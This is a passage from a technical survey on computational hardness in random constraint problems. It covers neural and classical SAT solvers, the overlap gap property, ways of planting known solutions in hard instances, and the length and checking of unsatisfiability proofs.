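An instance counted as solvable if any solver found a solution, including in extra-long runs of the focused search. The count excludes solvable instances that no solver solved, so the scores may be somewhat too high, but the ranking is unaffected. Comparing columns is riskier because the 3-SAT set contains more easy cases. Its formulas start at 70% of the satisfiability threshold, while the 4-SAT formulas start at 81%.

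The algorithmic thresholds avoid that problem:

| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | 3-coloring | 5-coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions exist up to | 4.267 | 9.931 | 4.687 | 13.669 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Survey or belief propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 | – | above 12.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | at most 3.48 | at most 10 |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | – | – |
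| rPI-GNN | – | – | at most 4.0 | at most 11.4 |

On 3-SAT, QuerySAT matches annealing, and NeuroSAT stops finding solutions about 11% below the satisfiability threshold. On 4-SAT, QuerySAT falls clearly behind annealing, and NeuroSAT stops at least 18% below the threshold. So 3-SAT is the easier test for the networks, but the best classical solver, the focused search, gets within 2% of the threshold on both. The networks did worse even though they ran longer. On 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables at density 9.4, the focused search took about 4 seconds on average, NeuroSAT 25 and QuerySAT 323.

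Skenderi and colleagues link the networks' decline on the harder problems to changes in the set of solutions, but the thresholds they report make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. On 4-SAT, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT both stop finding solutions before the ratio of clauses to variables reaches 9.38, where clustering begins. On 5-coloring, rPI-GNN stops well before the clustering threshold. Training only on small instances may explain part of the shortfall for NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, but not for rPI-GNN, which has no training set.

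A weak search strategy is another possible cause. Using *G4SATBench*, an earlier benchmark graded mainly by instance size, Li, Guo and Si (2023) found that graph neural networks learn something close to greedy local search and struggle to learn backtracking. Skenderi and colleagues themselves point out that greedy methods can fail before any clustering occurs.

### The overlap gap property

Experiments can show that particular solvers fail, but not that a better one is impossible. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) calls clustering a hypothetical explanation of hardness and contrasts it with the overlap gap property, which provably defeats whole classes of algorithms. A formula has this property if its solutions are never a medium distance apart: any two are either close together or far apart. (The overlap of two solutions is the extent to which they agree.)

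The property rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the input changes little. Suppose we replace the clauses of a 1,000-variable formula one at a time with new random ones until no original clauses remain. Suppose also that any two solutions to formulas in this sequence, whether to the same formula or to different ones, differ on either fewer than 100 or more than 200 variables, and that replacing one clause changes the algorithm's output on at most 50 variables.

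The first and last formulas are independent, so their solutions typically differ on about 500 variables. Along the sequence, the distance from the first output starts at zero and has to end above 200, but it can grow by at most 50 at a time. At some point it must land between 100 and 200, where no solution exists. The algorithm must therefore have failed on at least one formula in the sequence.

Gamarnik lists the methods that such arguments rule out on various random problems. These methods include many local and message-passing algorithms and a well-known quantum optimization method. The largest class is the algorithms that compute each variable's value as a polynomial of fairly low degree in the input data. Many researchers regard this class as a good stand-in for fast algorithms on random problems.

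For satisfiability problems with long clauses of k entries each, solutions exist up to a density of about $2^k \ln 2$, but the best algorithm with a proven guarantee works only up to about $2^k (\ln k)/k$. With 100 entries per clause, the first density is about 15 times the second. Kızıldağ's *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* cites Bresler and Huang's proof that low-degree polynomials fail to find solutions above roughly 4.9 times the second density. That proof needs a more complex gap involving many solutions at once, because gaps between pairs of solutions appear only at much higher densities.

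These proofs require k to be sufficiently large, and they do not cover 3-SAT, 4-SAT, or every practical algorithm. Simulated annealing is stable when it makes a fixed number of passes over the variables, but Angelini and colleagues note that this no longer holds when the number of passes grows with the formula. Skenderi and colleagues say the same of graph neural networks whose number of rounds grows. The overlap gap therefore does not explain the thresholds in their benchmark.

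### XOR-SAT: the same structure, but easy to solve

XOR-SAT replaces clauses with equations that require a sum of 0/1 variables to be odd or even, such as "x + y + z is odd". In random XOR-SAT with three variables per equation, solutions form clusters at about 0.818 equations per variable and run out at about 0.918, according to *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007). The clusters are more regular than in ordinary satisfiability. *Inside the clustering threshold for random linear equations* (2013) explains that freezing and clustering begin at the same density, and that the same variables are frozen in every cluster. Angelini and colleagues write that XOR-SAT also has the overlap gap property.

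The method schoolchildren learn for simultaneous equations solves these parity equations, even though the reasoning so far suggests they should be hard. Adding "x + y + z is odd" to "x + y + w is even" cancels x and y and leaves "z + w is odd". Gaussian elimination repeats such steps systematically until it finds a solution or a contradiction. At worst, its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables, whatever the density.

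Elimination can overcome the overlap gap because it is not stable. Changing one equation from odd to even affects every later equation derived from it and can change the final values of a large share of the variables, so the solution can jump across the gap. Elimination also relies on the constraints being linear equations, a structure that ordinary clauses lack.

Clustering still matters for faster methods. In *The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (2011), Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues proved exactly at what density the clusters appear. Below that density, an algorithm can find a solution in time proportional to the number of variables, but they knew of no algorithm that does so above it.

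Two other problems are also exceptions. Angelini and colleagues cite a proof that finding shortest paths in sparse random graphs has the overlap gap property, even though low-degree polynomials solve it. Kızıldağ gives the example of the binary perceptron, where the task is to choose weights of plus or minus one that satisfy random linear constraints. Almost all of its solutions are isolated from one another at every density, but at low densities fast algorithms find some of the few that are not.

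A tester can therefore call a density hard only for a stated class of algorithms with a stated amount of time. NeuroSAT fails on large 4-SAT formulas at density 8.5, but the focused search solves them easily. No known linear-time method solves XOR-SAT at density 0.9, but Gaussian elimination solves it routinely. A language model might imitate any of these solvers in its written reasoning, so testers need experiments to find which densities are hard for it.

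## Generating hard instances with a known answer

A tester who generates a hard puzzle also needs to know its answer. *Equation Planting* (Hen, 2019) describes these two requirements as largely contradictory. A puzzle is not hard for a program that can solve it quickly, but if no program can, the tester has no answer to grade against.

One way to get hard instances with known answers is to draw instances at random and label them with a solver, which works until they get too large for the solver. The other is to choose a solution first and build the instance around it. Planting a solution this way takes almost no computation at any size, but it can leave traces that make the instance much easier than it looks.

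### Labeling with a solver

At small sizes, a solver is the better choice because it can identify both SAT and UNSAT instances and leaves the random recipe's output unchanged. A formula with 75 variables, for example, is far below the solver's limit.

If the work near the satisfiability threshold keeps doubling with every 19.5 extra variables, a proof that takes 25 days at 700 variables would take more than two years at 800 and nearly 3,000 years at 1,000. Newer solvers and faster machines shift these figures, but the growth is still exponential.

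This limit applies mainly to UNSAT formulas. Local search can label very large SAT formulas by finding a satisfying assignment, but when it fails to find one, the formula may still be satisfiable. Discarding the formulas it fails on biases the test, because only formulas the labeling solver could handle remain.

Far above the threshold, a tester can label random formulas unsatisfiable without running a solver. By the first-moment bound, a random formula with 1,000 variables at density 6 is satisfiable with probability at most about 10^-47. The label is almost certainly correct, but this method produces no refutation that anyone could check.

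### How simple planting leaks the answer

The obvious way to plant a solution in a 3-SAT formula is to choose a random assignment A, draw random clauses, and discard every clause that A violates. The resulting formula is always satisfiable, with A as a witness.

A clause on three given variables can have eight patterns of negation. Under the planted solution A, one pattern makes all three entries false, three make exactly one entry true, three make two true, and one makes all three true. The generator discards only the first. The seven remaining patterns contain 21 entries, of which 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 are true under A. So 4/7 of the entries, or about 57%, agree with A, compared with 50% if all eight patterns were kept.

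A solver can exploit this by counting signs. It guesses that a variable is true if the variable appears more often without a negation than with one, and false otherwise. At density 4.27, each variable appears about 12.8 times on average, and about 7.3 of those appearances agree with A while 5.5 disagree. The majority is right for about 70% of variables, so in a 1,000-variable formula this count produces an assignment with about 300 errors, compared with 500 for a random guess. Local search that starts from this assignment, or whose flips follow the same bias, has a large advantage.

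The leak gets worse as clauses are added. Counting gives the correct value for about 87% of variables at density 20 and 96% at density 50. Raising the density of a planted formula to make it harder may therefore make it easier.

In ordinary random formulas, solutions also tend to match each variable's more common sign. Planting strengthens this tendency because it changes which formulas appear. Every assignment satisfies the same number of formulas of a given size, so picking a random assignment and then a random formula it satisfies makes all such pairs equally likely. A formula with a million solutions belongs to a million pairs, so it is a million times as likely to appear as a formula with one. Formulas with lopsided signs tend to have more solutions, so planting produces them more often.

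### Balancing the signs

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed a repair in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004). Their generator plants both A and its opposite, which flips every variable. It discards clauses that either assignment violates, namely those with zero or three true entries under A. The six remaining patterns have nine true entries and nine false ones in total, so counting signs gives no information about A.

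This worked against backtracking solvers, for which the formulas were about as hard as random ones. But Jia, Moore and Strain reported in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (2005) that WalkSAT solved them in polynomial time. Pairs of entries also still contain information, because two entries of the same clause have different truth values under A with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 in a random formula. An algorithm could combine these tendencies across the formula.

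Jia, Moore and Strain instead made clauses with many true entries rarer. Their generator accepts a clause with t true entries under A with probability proportional to $q^t$, for t of at least one and some q between zero and one. The share of entries that agree with A is then

$$\frac{(1+q)^2}{3+3q+q^2}.$$

At q = 1 this is the original 4/7. It equals one half when $q^2 + q = 1$, or q ≈ 0.618. Below that value most entries point away from A, so a solver that follows the signs moves away from A. Their experiments suggested that both backtracking and WalkSAT take exponential time on these formulas.

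A solver that knows about the deception can exploit it. At q = 0.5 and density 4.27, it can guess the less common sign for each variable and be right about 57% of the time. The open-source tool *concealSATgen* offers this deceptive method and also lets users directly control how many clauses have one, two or three true entries.

| Method | Clauses with 1 / 2 / 3 true entries | Entries that agree with A | Pairs in a clause that differ |
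|---|---|---|---|
| Discard violated clauses | 43% / 43% / 14% | 57% | 57% |
| Plant A and its opposite | 50% / 50% / 0% | 50% | 67% |
| q = 0.618 | 57% / 35% / 7% | 50% | 62% |
| q = 0.5 | 63% / 32% / 5% | 47% | 63% |
| Odd number of true entries | 75% / 0% / 25% | 50% | 50% |

### Planted parity equations

The last row of the table is the only mixture that balances both single entries and pairs. In a clause with one or two true entries, two of the three pairs differ, and in a clause with three true entries, none do. For half of all pairs to differ, a quarter of the clauses must have three true entries. Those clauses supply half of the true entries needed for a 50% balance, so every other clause can have only one true entry.

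Every clause then has an odd number of true entries under A, so a solver given this rule can replace each clause with a parity equation and apply Gaussian elimination. At density 4.27 there are more than four equations per variable, enough to recover essentially all of A. The instances that hide the solution most thoroughly from statistical methods can therefore be solved this way in polynomial time.

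Planted parity equations are still very hard for solvers that do not look for them. Hen generated systems in which every equation has three variables and every variable appears in three equations, then rewrote them as the kind of minimization problem that annealing hardware accepts. The solver was parallel tempering, which runs copies of a local search at different temperatures and swaps copies between temperatures. Its median time over 100 instances grew as about $e^{0.13n}$, where $n$ is the number of variables, so 50 extra variables multiplied it by more than 600. Adding moves that flip whole groups of variables did not improve the growth rate. Nearly optimal assignments typically differed from the solution on about 60% of the variables, so finding one gave no guidance about where the solution was.

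Hen suggests several disguises, such as giving the equations random weights, varying their length, or mixing in other kinds of constraints that the known solution also satisfies. Whether any disguise is provably hard to undo remained open.

### Quiet planting

In some problems, simple planting leaves no useful trace in the first place. A generator for graph coloring can divide the nodes into equal groups, give each group a color, and place edges at random between nodes in different groups. The colors are interchangeable and every node has the same expected number of neighbors, so there is no equivalent of counting signs. (The groups do need to be equal. With unequal groups, nodes in the largest one have fewer neighbors on average.)

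Krzakala and Zdeborová called this quiet planting in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009). The generator is still more likely to produce graphs with more colorings. But below the condensation threshold, large random graphs of the same density have the same number of colorings, up to factors too small to matter, so this bias has little effect. The planted graphs have the same typical properties as ordinary random ones, and the planted coloring looks like any other.

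Quiet planting works only for some problems and densities. It does not work for ordinary 3-SAT, because sign imbalances make the number of solutions vary too much from formula to formula. In coloring, message-passing methods can recover the planted solution of a large graph once the average number of neighbors exceeds $(k-1)^2$, where k is the number of colors. For three colors this threshold is 4, which is also the density at which condensation begins and planting stops being quiet.

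Five colors are much better for a tester. Condensation begins at 13.23 neighbors per node, but recovering the planted coloring becomes easy only at 16, so planted graphs remain hard at densities where random graphs no longer have colorings. Skenderi and colleagues timed local search on these planted graphs. At 13.5 neighbors per node, the planting was no longer strictly quiet, but the colorings were still very hard to find.

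### Tunable hardness in tests of annealing hardware

Physicists who test optimization machines faced the same problem and were already using the phrase "tunable hardness" in 2015. Their puzzles are Ising problems, in which each variable, called a spin, is +1 or −1. Some couplings between pairs of spins are satisfied when the two values are equal, and others when they are opposite. The task is to minimize the total weight of the unsatisfied couplings. A problem is frustrated when no assignment can satisfy every coupling.

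A planted answer is even more useful for spin glasses than for satisfiability. You can easily check that an assignment satisfies a formula, but finding an assignment that violates 200 couplings doesn't prove that no other assignment violates fewer. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, note that exact solvers soon need too much computation to find the minimum. They built problems with known minima for the D-Wave Two, a quantum annealing device, using up to 503 of its quantum bits.

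The generator chooses a random assignment to plant as the solution, then draws random closed loops along the connections of the chip. It sets the couplings in each loop to agree with the planted assignment, then reverses one. Any assignment must then violate at least one coupling in the loop, and the planted one violates exactly one. Since the planted assignment is optimal for every loop, it is also optimal for the problem formed by adding the loops together.

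The number of loops per spin controls difficulty. For loops of length eight or more, solving time peaked at about 0.17 loops per spin, both on the D-Wave device and with the strongest classical algorithm. Instances are easier below the peak because the loops rarely overlap and each is easy to solve alone, and easier above it because the couplings add up and the reversed ones are outweighed.

Hamze, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *From Near to Eternity*, identify summing the couplings of overlapping loops as a systematic weakness, because it leaves hints about the planted state. These hints are the Ising counterpart of the sign count in 3-SAT. In a loop of length eight, each coupling agrees with the planted state with probability 7/8. If five such loops share a connection, the sign of their summed coupling agrees with the planted state about 98% of the time.

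Hamze and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing a cubic lattice into small cubes that share corners but no edges, so no two cubes contribute to the same coupling. Each cube is a small frustrated problem with the planted assignment among its optimal solutions. The mixture of cube types controls the difficulty. On lattices with 512 spins, problems became harder as the share of cubes with all six faces frustrated rose toward 100%. In one type of mixture, problems with a share above 91% were about 100 to 1,000 times harder than random ones of the same size. The trend held for three different algorithms.

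The average number of optimal solutions per cube predicted difficulty better than the amount of frustration did. The hardest type of cube has eight such solutions, not counting complete reversals, so a solver faces many local choices that later turn out to be incompatible. Difficulty was still rising as the share of these cubes reached 100%, so harder mixtures may exist outside the scheme.

On a flat square lattice, the same approach produces the hardest problems at an intermediate setting. In *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019) mixed four types of square and measured difficulty with three algorithms. When they combined squares that have one optimal solution with squares that have three, the problems were hardest with about 35% of the first type. When the second type had four optimal solutions instead, the problems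 were hardest with about 45% of the first type. Even so, special methods for planar graphs solve all of these problems in polynomial time.

Another approach uses a solver to make the instance harder. Marshall, Martin-Mayor and Hen (2016), in *Practical engineering of hard spin-glass instances*, started with a random problem and repeatedly reversed one coupling at a time. They kept every change that lengthened the solving time and occasionally kept one that shortened it. The hardest of their 780 instances took about 250 times as long to solve as a typical random one. Their main method does not plant an answer, so it relies on the solver to find the answer as well as to measure difficulty. It is also limited to instances small enough to solve many times.

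*Chook* (Perera, Akpabio and colleagues, 2020) is an open-source package that collects several of the planting schemes. One of them, Wishart planting, couples every pair of spins, with strengths chosen so that the planted assignment exactly satisfies a set of linear equations. Chook also includes a modified version of frustrated loops with an extra setting that, at intermediate values, hides the problem's large-scale structure.

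| Scheme | Setting | Effect on heuristic solvers | Weakness or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated loops | Loops per spin | Peak near 0.17 for long loops | Overlapping loops hint at the answer |
| Cubic tiles | Mixture of cube types | Up to 100–1,000 times harder than random problems | Hardest mixture is at the edge of the range |
| Square tiles | Mixture of four square types | Peaks at 35% and 45% in two mixtures | Polynomial-time methods for flat graphs |
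| Parity equations | Number of variables | Time grows as about $e^{0.13n}$ | Gaussian elimination |
| Wishart | Equations per spin | Easy-hard-easy | Requires couplings between all pairs |

### Planting in a language-model benchmark

In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built NPPC, a generator for testing language models on 25 NP-complete problems. Models must give a solution, not just decide whether one exists, and the generator guarantees that every instance has one. The description of the generator attributes this guarantee to the generation process but doesn't give the sampling rule, so readers can't tell from it whether the 3-SAT formulas have the sign bias.

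The question matters little for these formulas. All ten difficulty levels have as many clauses as variables, from 5 of each at the lowest level to 80 of each at the highest. At density 1, discarding violated clauses would make the majority sign right for about 59% of variables, a weaker leak than at the threshold. More importantly, random formulas this sparse are almost always satisfiable anyway, and a classical solver barely has to search.

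One rule is usually enough to solve a sparse random 3-SAT formula. It takes a variable that appears with only one sign, sets it to satisfy all its clauses, removes those clauses, and repeats. This eliminates almost every clause of a large random formula with fewer than about 1.63 clauses per variable. Sparse formulas also have many solutions. An unplanted formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses has about 3 × 10^19 on average. At the lowest difficulty level, a random assignment satisfies five random clauses with probability 51%.

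Model accuracy nevertheless fell steeply across these levels, so the 3-SAT setting does control difficulty for language models. Raising it lengthens the formula but keeps the density fixed at an easy value. Yang and colleagues chose the settings by hand and checked them against model performance. They deliberately did not use classical solvers for this, arguing that difficulty for such solvers need not carry over to language models.

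At the highest graph-coloring level, by contrast, a generator does need planting or filtering to guarantee a three-coloring. Graphs at that level have 30 nodes and 80 edges, or about 5.3 neighbors per node, which is above the three-colorability threshold of 4.69 for large random graphs. But a solver can label ordinary random graphs of this size as three-colorable or not almost instantly. That would also supply graphs with no three-coloring, which a generator that guarantees a solution can never produce.

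## Which answers are cheap to check

A tester who planted a solution has an answer key, but an overseer usually doesn't and must work from what the solver returns. If the solver returns an assignment for a 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 854 clauses, the overseer can check it with at most 2,562 look-ups, one for each of the three literals in each clause. If the solver returns only "UNSAT", the overseer needs some reason to believe that none of the 2^200 possible assignments works.

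A complete record of a backtracking search, with every branch ending in a violated clause, would be one such reason. In Crawford and Auton's runs near the satisfiability threshold, formulas of this size took about 1,270 branch points on average, so the record would be manageable. As formulas grow, the record lengthens much faster than the work of checking an assignment. With 600 variables, checking an assignment takes 7,686 look-ups, while the record would have about two billion branch points if the search work keeps growing at the rate Crawford and Auton measured.

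A cleverer kind of record might be shorter. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) defines a proof system as a checking procedure that accepts a proof of every true claim and of no false one, and that runs in time polynomial in the length of the claim and the proof. This definition limits the time needed to check a proof of a given length, but not the length itself. *Introduction to Proof Complexity* (Beyersdorff, 2026) recounts Cook and Reckhow's theorem that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all UNSAT formulas exactly when NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

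### Resolution, line by line

Resolution is the proof system closest to what SAT solvers do. Its only rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines everything else in them into a new clause. For example, "b or x" and "c or not x" give "b or c", because x can make only one of the two clauses true. A refutation ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

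The nine-clause formula with four variables, which took 16 checks to refute by trying every assignment, has this refutation:

| Line | Derived clause | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not a, or b | "not a, or b, or d" and "not a, or b, or not d" |
| 2 | a, or not c | "a, or not c, or not d" and "a, or not c, or d" |
| 3 | a or c | "a or b or c" and "a, or not b, or c" |
| 4 | a | lines 2 and 3 |
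| 5 | b | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | not b, or not d | line 4 and "not a, or not b, or not d" |
| 7 | not d | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | c or d | line 5 and "not b, or c, or d" |
| 9 | not c, or d | line 4 and "not a, or not c, or d" |
| 10 | d | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | the empty clause | lines 7 and 10 |

A reader can check each line without knowing how anyone found it, though with only four variables this is not much less work than trying all the assignments.

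The refutation uses line 4 three times. The record of a plain backtracking search is a tree, so it would have to derive that clause again for each use. Buss and Nordström note that removing all such reuse can make a refutation exponentially longer. Clause-learning solvers keep the clauses they derive, so their basic search on an UNSAT formula amounts to a resolution refutation with reuse. As with plain backtracking, neither the search nor its record can be shorter than the shortest resolution refutation.

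### Pigeonhole formulas

A pigeonhole formula describes the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two pigeons in the same hole. It has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Each pigeon has a clause requiring it to be in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of these formulas has a length exponential in n.

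Beyersdorff gives a short argument for the weaker case of plain backtracking. It traces one path down the search tree, which branches at each step on whether a certain pigeon is in a certain hole. If another pigeon already occupies the hole, the path takes the "no" branch. Otherwise it takes the branch with the smaller subtree, which is at most half the size of the current one. The path never puts two pigeons in one hole, so it can end only when some pigeon has a "no" for all n holes. For each hole, either that "no" was a halving step, or an earlier "yes" had filled the hole and that "yes" was a halving step. The path therefore includes at least n halvings, so the tree has at least 2^n nodes.

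Solvers slow down as the number of holes grows. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) recorded 7 conflicts for the clause-learning solver Glucose with three holes and 7,100 with seven.

A person can refute the same formula by counting, and so can a proof system that works with inequalities. In cutting planes, true is 1, false is 0, and each clause becomes an inequality. The rules allow adding inequalities, multiplying them, and dividing them with rounding to whole numbers. With three pigeons and two holes, each pigeon's variables add up to at least 1, so all six variables add up to at least 3. For each hole, the variables of any two pigeons add up to at most 1. Adding the inequalities for the three pairs shows that twice the hole's total is at most 3, so the total is at most 1.5, which rounds down to 1. The two holes therefore total at most 2, which contradicts the 3. The same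 method gives polynomial-length refutations for any number of pigeons.

### Tseitin formulas

Tseitin formulas have a still shorter refutation outside resolution. Each edge of a graph is a variable, and each node has a constraint that the number of true edges touching it is either odd or even. The generator gives an odd number of nodes the "odd" constraint. Adding up the true edges at every node counts each one twice, once at each end, so the total must be even, but the constraints make it odd. Lecture notes from McGill University derive this contradiction as 0 = 1 by adding the equations for a triangle.

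Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution refutations of these formulas are exponentially long when the graph is an expander. In an expander, every set of up to half the nodes has many edges leading out of it.

Resolution works only with clauses, and a parity equation with $b$ variables takes $2^{b-1}$ of them. Adding the equations for a set of nodes cancels the edges inside the set and leaves an equation about the edges leading out. In a ladder-shaped graph, we can add the equations node by node from one end to the other and never have more than three edges leading out, so each intermediate equation takes at most four clauses. In an expander, any order of adding nodes passes through sets with many outgoing edges, and an equation with 20 such edges takes 524,288 clauses. This explains why adding the equations node by node fails on expanders, while Urquhart's theorem covers every resolution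 refutation.

Verma built pairs of Tseitin formulas, one on an expander graph and one on a ladder graph, to compare solvers with language models. At about 60 variables, the median conflict count was 5,550 for expanders and 117 for ladders. How hard these formulas are to check depends heavily on the overseer's method. An overseer who notices the parity requirements can refute either kind in one pass, but one who follows resolution steps can manage only the ladder formulas.

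### Why random formulas have long refutations

The width of a refutation is the number of entries in its longest clause. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed in 2001 that a short refutation can always be turned into a narrow one. If a formula has n variables, at most k entries per clause and a refutation of length S, then it also has a refutation of width at most $k + C\sqrt{n \ln S}$, for some constant C. So if every refutation has width at least w,

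$$S \ge \exp\left(\frac{(w-k)^2}{C^2 n}\right).$$

When w is a fixed fraction of n, S grows exponentially. In *Are Short Proofs Narrow?*, Beyersdorff, Chew and colleagues call this arguably the main technique for proving that resolution refutations are long.

Random formulas require wide clauses because their constraints are thinly spread. In a large random 3-SAT formula of fixed density, any small enough collection of clauses is satisfiable, so a refutation must use at least s of the original clauses, where s is proportional to n. Each clause in the refutation has a count, which is the smallest number of original clauses that imply it. The count is 1 for an original clause and at least s for the empty clause, and a clause derived by resolution has a count no greater than the sum of its two parents' counts. The first clause whose count reaches s/2 therefore has a count below s.

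A collection of that size contains many variables that occur in only one of its clauses. Each of these variables must also appear in the derived clause. If one did not, we could change its value to satisfy the one original clause it occurs in, without affecting anything else, and the collection would not imply the derived clause. The derived clause is therefore very wide.

Chvátal and Szemerédi had already proved in 1988, by a different method, that random formulas at any fixed density above the threshold almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) includes a machine-checked version of the combinatorial part of their argument.

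### How refutation length falls with density

Adding clauses to a random 3-SAT formula makes refutations shorter, but only gradually. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, Beame, Karp and colleagues analyzed a search that sets the variables in a fixed order. The search produces refutations of length about $2^{n/\alpha}$, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where n is the number of variables and α is the number of clauses per variable.

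This is because setting variables reduces some clauses to the easy two-entry case. After the search has set t variables, about 1.5αt clauses have lost one false entry and have two left. Once there is more than one such clause per remaining variable, these clauses alone are almost always UNSAT, and a solver can prove that they are in polynomial time. On a typical branch, this happens when t reaches about 2n/(3α). For it to happen on every branch, the constant must be larger, but the number of guesses still falls in proportion to 1/α.

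Ben-Sasson and Galesi (2001) proved a nearly matching lower bound for every refutation that doesn't reuse derived clauses, so plain backtracking cannot do much better than the upper bound by choosing variables differently. For resolution with reuse, Beame and colleagues proved a weaker lower bound, with an exponent of roughly n/α⁴. Crawford and Auton's measurements fit a gradual decline in difficulty as density rises, although at density 10 their solver's work grew somewhat more slowly with n than an exponent proportional to 1/α would predict. The theorems don't specify the constants and describe large formulas, so they can't explain or rule out a difference of that size.

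Polynomial-length resolution refutations appear only at densities that rise with n, the number of variables. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* cites a proof that resolution remains inefficient for formulas with up to about n^1.5 clauses. For a formula with 1,000 variables, that is about 32 clauses per variable, ignoring constant factors.

### Refuting random formulas without resolution

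A tester can label a dense random formula UNSAT from its density alone and almost never be wrong. A refutation algorithm may occasionally return no answer, but it must never label a satisfiable formula UNSAT.

The best-known efficient algorithms are spectral, meaning they use the eigenvalues of a matrix. The idea is easiest to see with parity constraints on pairs of variables. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, an assignment becomes a list x of n such numbers. We can build a symmetric matrix M from the constraints so that $x^T M x$ equals the number of satisfied constraints minus the number of violated ones. For all 2^n assignments, this quantity is at most n times the largest eigenvalue of M, which a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

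*How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) applies the idea to longer constraints by using larger matrices, with rows for combinations of variables. Given slightly more than n^1.5 random three-entry clauses, its algorithm certifies that under every assignment the eight patterns of true and false entries occur about equally often. About one clause in eight then has three false entries, so the algorithm gives a strong refutation, a proof that no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses.

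Allen and colleagues note that researchers first managed to refute random 3SAT formulas efficiently at roughly n^1.5 clauses in 2001 and had not fundamentally improved on that since. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that short refutations exist at n^1.4 clauses. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) describes these as witnesses of polynomial size, but nobody had an efficient way to find them. A formula in this range would be hard to refute, but the refutation would be easy to check if someone could supply it.

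| Clauses in a random 3-SAT formula | Density with 1,000 variables | Refutations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiple of n, above the threshold | for example 6 | Exponentially long in resolution |
| About n^1.4 | 16 | Short ones exist outside resolution |
| About n^1.5 | 32 | Spectral methods find them efficiently |
| About n²/log n | 145 | Backtracking finds them in polynomial time |

The densities in the last three rows ignore constant factors, so they show the order of the ranges better than their exact positions.

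*Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (2016) states Feige's 2002 hypothesis for random 3-SAT: for any δ above zero, there is a constant density at which no polynomial-time algorithm can certify that at most a fraction 1 − δ of the clauses can be satisfied at once. The hypothesis is unproved. Even if it is true, short certificates could exist that no efficient algorithm can find.

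Lower bounds for stronger proof systems are also incomplete. *Random Θ(log n)-CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes* (Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues) proves exponential lower bounds for random formulas whose clause length grows with the logarithm of n, but its technique does not work for clauses of fixed length, such as those in 3-SAT. An overseer who receives only a random UNSAT formula therefore has a task that is hard for every known method, though this hardness is proven for only some of them.

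### What solvers write down

Modern solvers can log the clauses they learn so that a separate program can check an UNSAT verdict. The log leaves out most of the intermediate steps. For the nine-clause formula, it could have four lines: "a or c", "a", "b" and the empty clause. To check the first line, the checker sets a and c to false. The clause "a or b or c" then forces b to be true, which violates "a or not b or c". The checker tests each line this way, following forced values until a clause is violated, and then adds the line to the formula.

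Solvers also use shortcuts that go beyond resolution. The usual log format, DRAT, permits clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. It also lets the solver introduce new variables as abbreviations. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) explain in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, up to polynomial factors. Extended resolution has short refutations of pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas, but a solver still has to find useful abbreviations.

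Heule and colleagues produced one of the best-known large proofs of this kind. They asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. A split exists for every n up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second, but none exists once n reaches 7,825.

"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" reports that the formula for 7,825 was small, with 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses after simplification. Solving it as a million subproblems took about 35,000 processor hours, or roughly two days on 800 cores. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after heavy compression, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how to divide the search. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check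 it in another 16,000, so checking the impossibility claim takes nearly as much computation as finding it did.

No person can read such a proof, so an overseer has to trust the checking program. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) reduces the trust needed by introducing a log format that lists the clauses to use at each step, in order. This makes the checker simple enough to fit in 25 lines of Python. The paper also proves a version of the checker correct in the proof assistant Coq.

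On 280 UNSAT formulas from solver competitions, an optimized but unverified checker took 14 minutes with detailed logs, compared with 30 hours for a standard checker with ordinary logs. The 14 minutes don't include adding the detail, which required running a modified standard checker first. For the Pythagorean proof, the detailed logs filled 389 terabytes, and the verified checker needed 2,608 processor days. Battleman, Reeves and Heule, in *Problem Partitioning via Proof Prefixes*, describe the same two steps as typical practice, with one program adding hints to the log and a formally verified checker then reading it.

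Even a perfect checker only confirms that the formula is UNSAT. Someone still has to confirm that the formula expresses the original question. For the Pythagorean problem this was easy, since the program that generated the formula had 19 lines of code.

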